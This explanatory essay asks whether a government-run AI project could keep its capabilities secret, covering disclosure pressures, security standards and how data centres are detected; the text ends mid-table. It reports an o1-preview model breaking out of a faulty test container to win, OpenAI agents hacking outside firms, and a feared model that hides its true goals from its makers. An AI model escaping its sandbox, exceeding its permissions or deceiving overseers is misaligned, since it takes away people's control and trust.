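# Could a government-run AI project keep its capabilities secret?

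## What a government AI project would be, and what it might hide

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI systems, and they publish a good deal about what those systems can do, partly because they have to persuade customers, investors and recruits. A government could instead run an AI effort as a classified project. The state would direct the work, the law would require officials and contractors to keep it secret, and the legislature would fund it through appropriations. The United States built the first atomic bombs this way in the Manhattan Project of the 1940s, which people who propose a national AI effort often cite. Such a project would have less reason to reveal its capabilities because it would have no customers to persuade. But it would still need money, people, buildings and electricity, and somebody would eventually want to use what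 it had made, all of which could make secrecy harder.

### Four things to hide

"Secret" is too coarse a word for this question, because the people running a classified project can try to hide at least four different things:

1. Its existence, meaning the fact that the project is under way at all. A ministry rents a large data centre through a shell company, say, and tells the neighbours that it stores tax records there.
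2. The feasibility of a capability, meaning the fact that someone can achieve it or already has. Here everyone may know that the ministry works on AI. What they don't know is that its model can now break into a well-defended bank overnight.
3. The method, meaning the knowledge of how to do it. During the First World War Germany mass-produced ammonia for explosives by the Haber-Bosch process and kept that process from others. The Americans, as Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recounts, fell back on a different process that took enormous amounts of electricity, and President Wilson had a dam started at Muscle Shoals to supply it.
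4. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An engineer who copies them onto a drive walks out with the model, even if she has no idea how her colleagues trained it.

A government can lose one of these secrets and keep the rest. Germany's enemies knew that a modern state could make its own ammonia, but they lacked the best method. A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model and learn what it can do, but may be unable to train its successor. A project can also hide its progress after its existence becomes common knowledge. For any large AI project, that is probably more realistic than hiding its existence, now that governments discuss AI every week.

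Spies therefore have different targets, including model weights and information about AI projects. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to those models than the American government has. In October 2026, American prosecutors brought a case alleging that a software engineer at OpenAI hid a recording device in a room at one of the company's offices. Staff often met there to discuss government engagements, product plans and strategic decisions, according to the court complaint described in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). Such a device could not capture model weights, but it could reveal which projects exist and which are working.

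That last item, feasibility, can be valuable to a rival even without any details of the method. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign ministry of defence is considering research that would cost $5 billion and be worth $20 billion if it succeeded. Its advisers put the chance of success at one in ten, so the expected return is only $2 billion and the ministry spends its money elsewhere. Then it learns that another country has obtained the capability. The advisers still can't be certain that their own research would succeed, because they don't know the method and the other country may have taken a different route. But the project is worth funding once they put the chance above one in four. More generally, a rival that learns something works can spend less on alternatives and move money and people towards it.

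The same news also helps defenders. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect private data for decades. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Even so, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The disclosure therefore changed what some skilled people were working on before anyone could use the attack. An intelligence agency that had found the same attack and hoped to make it practical one day would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

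### Why a private laboratory talks

Anthropic is a company, though, and companies face pressures that such an agency does not. Four of them matter here.

A company can hardly sell a capability widely and keep its feasibility secret. Buyers want to know what a model does before they pay for it, and anyone with an account, including a rival's employees, can find out more by trying it. A competitor may also gain some of the capability itself by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, American companies have lost something valuable through ordinary access to their models, even though the weights stayed secure.

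The need for capital also pushes companies to disclose what their models can do. A company pays for chips and electricity long before the resulting model earns anything, so its investors want evidence that the model will be worth the money. The company can show some of that evidence in private, but this gets harder as it courts more investors, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to convince almost everyone. The same pressure leads companies to exaggerate. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, reports a common suspicion that even the industry's warnings of catastrophe are an indirect way to advertise powerful products before the companies go public, and complains that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories to judge. Foreign governments are outsiders too and can't take a company's claims at face value, so a commercial announcement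 reveals less to them about feasibility than a stolen internal memo with the same words would.

The third pressure comes from staff. Able researchers can choose where they work, and many want to join whoever is ahead and take public credit for their work, so a company that wants to hire them has to make it known that it is ahead. Current employees also reveal information. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then confirmed part of this in an essay and added that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The public thus learned something about models that no customer had used.

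Finally, a company has to answer its competitors' announcements. If one laboratory reports a striking result and another stays silent, customers, investors and recruits will tend to conclude that the silent one has fallen behind, whatever it has developed internally. One disclosure therefore tends to lead to others, and the companies would find it hard to stop this even if they would all prefer that everyone disclosed less.

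OpenAI's mathematics release shows how strong these pressures can be. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, though OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026). Nobody could buy the model, so immediate sales do not explain the release, but a wish to impress investors and recruits or keep up with rivals might. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) credits unreleased systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems, and two companies with results in the same field have a reason to keep up with each other. OpenAI may also have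 published the theorems because it thought mathematicians should have them.

Whatever the motive for the release, every other laboratory and government learned from it that a machine could do mathematics of this kind in October 2026. They did not have to trust OpenAI, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. The company kept the model's weights secret. A state laboratory with the same model could have kept the manuscripts secret too, and none of the four pressures would have pushed it to release them.

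Some of what the public knows about AI capabilities does not come from such pressures. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into outside companies. The attacks demonstrated the agents' capabilities, though nobody had planned them for that purpose, and the victims would have noticed even if the agents had been publicly funded.

### How far the government might go

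"Government AI project" can mean very different arrangements, and how many of the four pressures remain depends on how deeply the government is involved.

One extreme is a state laboratory, where officials own the computers, employ the researchers and decide what leaves the building. Commercial pressure should be weakest here because the laboratory has no customers or shareholders, although it would still have to compete for staff. Some of the public bodies now proposed would come close to this. Kim, a professor of business administration, uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that took over the Muscle Shoals dam, as his model. He describes calls for the government to play a larger part in managing computing capacity, electricity, data, and AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and national defence.

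A consortium under a defence contract is a less drastic step. The government would bring together the leading companies' computers and researchers and pay them to work towards a goal that it sets. This is roughly what Berg and Ho (2025) mean by the term in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They give it three defining features: the US government initiates the project, the private sector's AI resources are consolidated, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. They put those peaks at 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. They deliberately leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private firms. Those two questions matter most here, because a contractor with a classified contract may well have ordinary customers and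 shareholders too, and its managers would then have to promote the company while keeping quiet about its classified work.

The lightest form is close supervision, in which companies keep developing and selling their models while officials watch. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, described the idea in October 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the government is informed" at each step, without holding developers back. All four commercial pressures would continue. The government might learn of a capability some months before everyone else, but it could not expect the company to keep quiet for long without ordering it to, and probably paying it too.

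Ownership is a separate matter. In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). On this he partly agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). There are also proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. Owning more of a company would not necessarily help a government keep its capabilities secret, because a part-owner gains when the share price rises, and impressive announcements raise share prices. A government with a minority stake might therefore have its own reasons to welcome publicity.

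### Where things stand at the end of 2026

The best-known proposal for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which the Commission defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked for the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the project's supplies to have a "DX" rating, a priority status that puts defence orders ahead of a supplier's other work.

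Neither request concerns secrecy or calls for a state laboratory. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and added that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. So the proposal that did most to attach the Manhattan Project's name to AI is for something like the consortium. Its backers drew the comparison because they wanted speed and money, and they left open whether the project would also be secret.

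No such programme has followed in public. The US government likens its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission is a science programme. Its first round comprised 278 research projects, and its aim is not to train a bigger chatbot, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The government's actions in the autumn of 2026 were closer to supervision. On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable models at the time. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of several voluntary measures in a month when binding safeguards stalled in Congress. Townhall reports that under the accord each developer agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside its laboratories. If the companies keep to that, a few more outsiders will see what unreleased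 models can do.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton. (His administration now says "super intelligence" where others say artificial intelligence.) It is a task force rather than a laboratory, and it has 120 days to send the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, which implies that officials do not reliably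 hear about them now. When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). His statement plainly indicates that the administration does not mean to build the technology itself, at least in what it tells the public.

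Others want it to go much further. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued on 30 October that the technology is a weapon of mass destruction and does not belong in the hands of oligarchs. Three days later, after readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he clarified that he wants the state to seize the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence). His argument is about who should control the technology, and the nationalised laboratory he wants might be more open to the public than the companies are today. Adam Thierer had already opposed such proposals in June, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees them as the demand for political control that eventually follows every technological revolution.

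By the start of December, regulation had momentum. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider requiring audits and letting the government block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for the new session that include hearings, incident reporting, chip export controls, and disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Such rules would make the companies reveal more than they do now. Unless the rules included an exemption, they would also be hard to reconcile with any plan to classify the same work.

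No state appears to have said publicly that it is training its own frontier model. The leading American models come from companies. China's developers are also companies, though with considerable state policy and capital behind them, and the House Homeland Security Committee believes that Beijing deliberately encourages them to publish their weights so that other countries come to depend on Chinese models. Publishing weights is nearly the opposite of running a classified project. However, the committee's report has a classified annex, so its public findings leave out some of what its members were told. The lack of any announcement is also weak evidence that no secret project exists, since a well-hidden project would look the same from outside as no project at all.

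## The case that public funding would allow secrecy

A project funded by appropriations would have fewer occasions to reveal its capabilities, because it would not face most of the pressures that lead private laboratories to disclose theirs.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can find undiscovered flaws in the software that runs power stations. A company would soon show it to utilities and investors. A classified project has one funder, so its director can show the model to a minister, a budget official and a few legislators with security clearances, in a room where phones are banned. If they are impressed, the funding continues, and only they have learned what an investor would have learned. The director has to persuade roughly the same people the next year, and has no share price to support or launch to prepare in the meantime.

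The project would not have to keep up with rivals at home either. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a single national project would face no competitive pressure to sell its most advanced systems. This is one of their reasons for thinking that a single project would make a coup easier, since a small group could keep the strongest models to itself.

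For this part of the case to work, the state has to absorb the leading private laboratories or prevent them from training frontier models. If OpenAI and Anthropic continued independently, they would probably soon reach similar capabilities and announce them, and foreign governments would learn what the state was hiding. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the president might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept government contracts and to control who receives the necessary chips, which would come close to banning frontier training anywhere else. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

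The state also has powers over people that a company lacks. A company can fire an engineer who talks about her work, and perhaps sue her, but a state can imprison her. It can also deny clearance to anyone it distrusts, move all the staff to an isolated site and assign counter-intelligence officers to look for spies among them. Someone may still leak, and a satellite may still photograph the data centre, but a foreign government would have to work to get information that companies now publish.

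### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government-run AI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument is mainly a prediction that once officials see that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) is close, they will not leave it to start-ups, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one.

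He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than soldiers taking over the laboratories. It would perhaps be a joint venture between the government, the big cloud companies and AI laboratories that agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a room built to keep eavesdroppers out. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Elsewhere, contractors would build a trillion-dollar cluster of chips at record speed.

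Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security against theft is nearly enough on its own to make a government project necessary. He believes that China can already steal both the laboratories' methods and their model weights, and that a private company probably cannot defend itself against the full effort of a major intelligence service. In his view, only the state has the necessary intelligence agencies and can physically guard the data centres.

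He says little about commercial publicity. He complains that competition makes companies race and neglect safety, but not that it makes them publicize their work. In a footnote he observes that companies now keep to themselves key algorithmic advances that they would have published a couple of years earlier. So his essay supports the claim that a state could guard its methods and weights better than a company can, but gives much less support to the claim that a state could hide what its models can do.

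Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* does not support the claim that a state could hide the project itself. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and compares this with March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of the first Covid shutdowns. Nobody could overlook a vote of that size, or the merger of the leading laboratories. He doesn't want the project hidden, either. In a footnote he recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says that this time they probably should, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He would also offer other countries a share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own attempts. They would be unlikely to accept without some idea of what the Americans had achieved.

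Situational Awareness dates its predictions, so they can be partly checked. It predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after demonstrations such as an AI autonomously hacking critical systems. The project would be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would have begun by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

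As of early December 2026, his prediction about the alarm looks fairly accurate, but his prediction about the response has yet to be proved right. OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July, and officials have become more involved. In mid-2026, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models only to users the US government had selected, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. But the laboratories have not merged, Congress has not voted trillions for them, and the autumn's accord and task force leave the companies in charge of development. It will be two more years before anyone can call his central forecast wrong.

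The GPT-5.6 preview also bears on secrecy, because the government chose who could use the models but did not stop OpenAI from advertising them. OpenAI announced all three by name and ranked them by price and performance.

### What the security would involve

Aschenbrenner leaves out most of the practical detail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) supplies much of it. The report, written for Gladstone AI, draws on a year of research and more than 100 interviews with people including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory researchers. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". If they are right, a new project would start with methods that Beijing already has, and could protect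 only what it discovered afterwards.

Harris and Harris want protection at Security Level 5 (SL5), a standard from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. SL5 applies to systems that the world's most capable intelligence services would attack as a top priority. Staff keep the model weights on a network with no outside connection, inspect devices routinely and disable most communication in the hardware itself. They also add noise and time delays to the computers' operation, because a machine's power use, sounds and radio emissions reveal information. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model (the layout of its parts) from the power consumption of its hardware. They consider it plausible that some states can extract the weights themselves by such means, although they have blacked out the passage that might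 explain why.

A state cannot reach SL5 quickly. An expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that SL4, the level below, would take at least eighteen months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. One reason is that the servers have to stand well away from the outer walls, which changes the plan of the whole site. Harris and Harris would build on open land far from any city, where a foreign team has fewer places to hide its listening equipment and the site appears in fewer municipal records.

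The same design includes protection against sabotage. Special forces operators who visited a data centre thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. After such an attack, a project in a race would have to move its work to a less secure building, where a spy could steal the weights.

None of this protects the method if researchers talk. Current and former lab staff told Harris and Harris that one expert can explain certain algorithmic insights to another in ten minutes, and that some of these might make training ten times as efficient. In their hypothetical example, a stolen insight cuts the cost of a $10 billion model to $1 billion. Harris and Harris therefore propose intrusive controls on staff, such as asking where their relatives live and reviewing their personal phones and laptops.

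It also proposes that the project have its own counter-intelligence team to look for spies and disrupt rival AI projects from the first day, because the operators interviewed for it insisted that defence alone would fail. The team might well catch spies before they reached the site. But a foreign government that discovered the operation would learn how seriously the Americans took the technology.

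The report is persuasive that a state could add a great deal to what companies do now, but it is harder to judge how much would be enough. Many of the sources are anonymous, long passages are redacted, and people who have spent their careers breaking into buildings may overestimate how easy it is. Even a state would depend on equipment it does not control. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. An attacker who took over these chips would have privileged access to the server. Harris and Harris expect moving such supply chains to America or its allies to take years.

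Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for a secure national project alone. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, and such a project would cost significantly more per year. Harris and Harris suggest that the government fund security, control and oversight, while private investors pay for better models and receive profits from any that the project could sell securely. The project would then have some reason to impress customers and investors, which undercuts the case that public funding would allow secrecy.

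### Could a company stay silent too?

The case also assumes that a private laboratory could not keep its capabilities secret for long. Hadshar defends a similar claim in an online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* Another participant had imagined five equally advanced laboratories, none of which sells its latest model, because each expects the others to undercut any high price it charges.

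Hadshar was sceptical. Any one of the five could start selling at any time, so their restraint would be fragile. The laboratories would also need revenue eventually, because they "can't just exist on investment forever". She added that she is not an economist and would welcome disagreement.

The other participant granted that the scenario was moderately unlikely, but illustrated it with invented figures. Setting up sales would cost each laboratory $10 million. A laboratory that sold alone could make $100 million, but if several sold, competition would push prices down to running costs and each would lose its $10 million. They might all foresee this and stay out of the market. Even so, Hadshar's point supports the premise, because a legislature can fund a loss-making project for as long as it likes, whereas investors eventually want their money back.

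But a company that needs revenue doesn't have to sell its best model. Hadshar acknowledges that a laboratory with a big lead could charge high prices for weaker models and keep the strongest for itself. Companies already hold models back. IAPS's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition in 2025. OpenAI did not plan to release it for months. The article argues that this will become more common, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its competitors can't use it. *Model access for third parties*, a post from July 2026, lists five ways outsiders could fall behind a laboratory's own staff and predicts that the most severe will be companies never releasing their best models.

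These examples show companies withholding access to their models, though. OpenAI did not release its mathematics model, but by announcing the medal it revealed that such a model was feasible. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a company that trained artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default conceal the achievement itself, and that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know. He guesses that three to nine months already pass between a leading capability first existing and its public announcement, and he expects companies to lengthen this gap.

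Executives would have strong motives for secrecy, since they would fear a public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and officials who might shut them down. The work would also need fewer people because the AI would do much of the research. That would leave fewer employees to object than Google had when staff protested against Maven, its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House early. A president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but will see the whistleblower as a traitor if already in on the secret.

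If Kokotajlo is right, commercial pressure to release a model is weakest when a company has most to hide. A company wants to sell an ordinary new model, but if a model can do the work of its best researchers, the company may gain more by using it privately for six months. Hadshar's remark still holds, because that delay is temporary, and the two views together suggest that public funding mainly allows secrecy to last longer. The extra time would matter a great deal for a capability that a state wants to hide for a decade, such as a way of breaking a rival's codes, but much less if AI research sped up so sharply that the important events all happened within one year, as Kokotajlo thinks they might.

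He concedes that he could be wrong about companies if the best way to train AGI turned out to be letting it learn from millions of customers' conversations, which a company could hardly do in secret. A classified project would then have a worse problem, since it would have no customers.

The state's security measures do not depend on public funding either. Hadshar expects that the US government could provide SL4 protection, and maybe SL5, to two to five separate projects. Those projects could be companies. Officials already clear and inspect private defence contractors, and they could do the same for an AI laboratory funded by its customers. Public funding would therefore mainly remove the need to sell products and raise capital, since a government could supply most of the guards, clearances and isolated networks without it.

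### A bigger target

Putting everything into one project may also make spies try harder. Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, finds the overall effect on security unclear. One project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on each and better access to the government's help. But it may be larger, and a rival may attack it earlier and with more determination. In the discussion, Hadshar gives a toy example in which the government merges three laboratories of 100 people each and adds funding to beat China. The merged project grows to 1,000 people, which gives a foreign intelligence service more than three times as many people to approach.

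Some readers were not convinced. One commenter supposed that an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single central project. With three projects, the attacker would have to spread its effort, so its chance against each might fall to 33%. The chance that at least one theft succeeds would then be about 70% (1 − 0.67³). On these numbers, which the commenter admitted were made up, the central project is safer unless its prominence raises the attacker's chance against it from 50% to more than 70%. The calculation assumes that all three projects hold equally valuable models and that the three attempts are independent. If the attacker had compromised a supplier that the projects shared, it might steal from all three, and the difference in risk between three projects and one would shrink.

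Another critic said that Forethought should compare projects with equally capable models. The models would then be equally worth stealing, and the central project would guard its model better. Hadshar replied that Beijing might conclude from the project's founding that AGI matters above everything else and that Washington means to dominate. It would then try harder to steal the same model.

Her reply holds only if Beijing knows the project exists, but almost nobody in this debate proposes keeping it entirely hidden. The kind of project Aschenbrenner describes would send Beijing a strong signal on the day Congress voted to fund it, perhaps two years before the secure buildings were ready. Until then, the project could be less safe than a company that had attracted less attention.

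### Fewer people to catch mistakes

Kokotajlo objects to secret training mainly because too few people would check the work. He expects a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether the most advanced models can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of the checkers' worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them could leak information. He thinks the most likely result is an AI system that is more capable than humans, does not have the goals its makers intended, and has convinced the people in charge that it does.

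He would rather let the public know what the latest models can do, and publish the developers' reasons for believing them safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models that a company uses internally. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not get them. He believes this openness would have little downside, because China's intelligence services will find out what is going on anyway, and that it would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

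This is mostly an argument that secrecy would be unwise, and a government could accept the argument and still classify the work. But mistakes can also end secrecy. In a test that Harris and Harris describe, OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a hacking exercise in a software container, a sealed-off part of a computer. A bug kept the container from starting. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found an opening the testers had accidentally left, and used it to start a new container and win the exercise. A more capable model that got out of a classified site and into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would show the victims what it could do. Such an escape becomes more likely when fewer people are looking for openings.

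Hastings-Woodhouse's partial answer is to build the missing critics into the project. She takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, but proposes ways to make one safer. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent channel, where a surrogate would argue their case to keep them anonymous. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models.

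For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC is a good precedent for moving a warning quickly once somebody has noticed the danger, but it does less to address Kokotajlo's worry that nobody will notice. The board and the auditors could help with that if they were numerous and independent enough, but they would all need clearances, and each additional person would increase the risk of a leak.

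## The case that the project would be seen

Clearances, guards and isolated networks protect the work inside a building but don't hide the building itself. A large AI project needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, enough electricity for a small city, and cooling equipment. Other governments can photograph the building and its power and cooling equipment, though not the chips. Almost anyone else can too, because commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

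Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against a government AI project partly because it would be easy to see. They imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, would try to build superintelligence first. The compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". They think it would alarm the Chinese government, which they doubt would wait quietly for the US to succeed.

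Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it, then blackmail an insider into tampering with the training data, or hack the system so that the finished model turns out mediocre and nobody knows why. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and no great power would accept falling far behind.

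The threat of sabotage works only against a project that a rival can find, so a government would be safe from it for as long as its project stayed hidden.

Building a data centre underground to hide it can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps them. An underground site might therefore take between five and ten years. Total spending would run to several hundred billion dollars, and the digging would use up money meant for chips. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and they could hardly enlarge the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Meanwhile, a rival would have years to sabotage construction or threaten something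 else the builders value.

All of this concerns protecting the largest computer in the world from missiles. A government that only wanted to hide a smaller cluster could put it in an old mine and might avoid much of the expense.

### What gives a data centre away

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre would have to be to escape inspectors if countries agreed to limit AI and one of them cheated. An intelligence service looking for a foreign classified project has much the same problem, with less help from the country it is searching. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

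The search can start with chip purchases. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so output is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of this remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

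A large purchase could still go unseen within that limit, because a tenth of the missing chips would be 100,000. Tracing also shows who owns a chip but not what it is used for. If a cloud company buys 100,000 chips and sets them aside for a classified contract, those chips still count among the 15.7 million.

Construction is harder to disguise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts found a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi when they knew only the county. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also found others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roofs went on. A finished data centre can look like a warehouse at first, but the Federation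 of American Scientists points out that it has generators and cooling equipment around its edges instead of lorries and loading bays.

A training cluster draws power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings' use varies over the day. An analyst with the electricity company's records could look for that steady demand, but would still have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A foreign analyst would have to steal the records first. The government could avoid creating these records by generating its own power, but the exhaust stacks of large gas turbines are visible to satellites.

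Cooling equipment is the best clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Epoch AI's analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting and measuring its fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Moving fans also leave coloured smears in some images, and Epoch relied partly on these when it judged in August 2026 that one of Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia was running.

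Network traffic reveals much less. While a model trains, its chips constantly exchange updates over the site's internal network. Only occasional downloads and uploads use the internet, and staff can prevent even those by disconnecting the cluster, as a secure site would do anyway. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from the cooling plant have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country. They are most helpful with underground sites, which cameras can't capture.

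### How small is small enough?

For satellite detection, Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample is small and has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show where in that range the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

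Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, compare sites from 100 H100-equivalents upwards. The largest, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, draws about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network included. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a real site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment, so Huawei's chips apparently need more power for the same work.

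| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What else draws as much | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Millions of ordinary American businesses | Very low: it fits in a 12-metre container |
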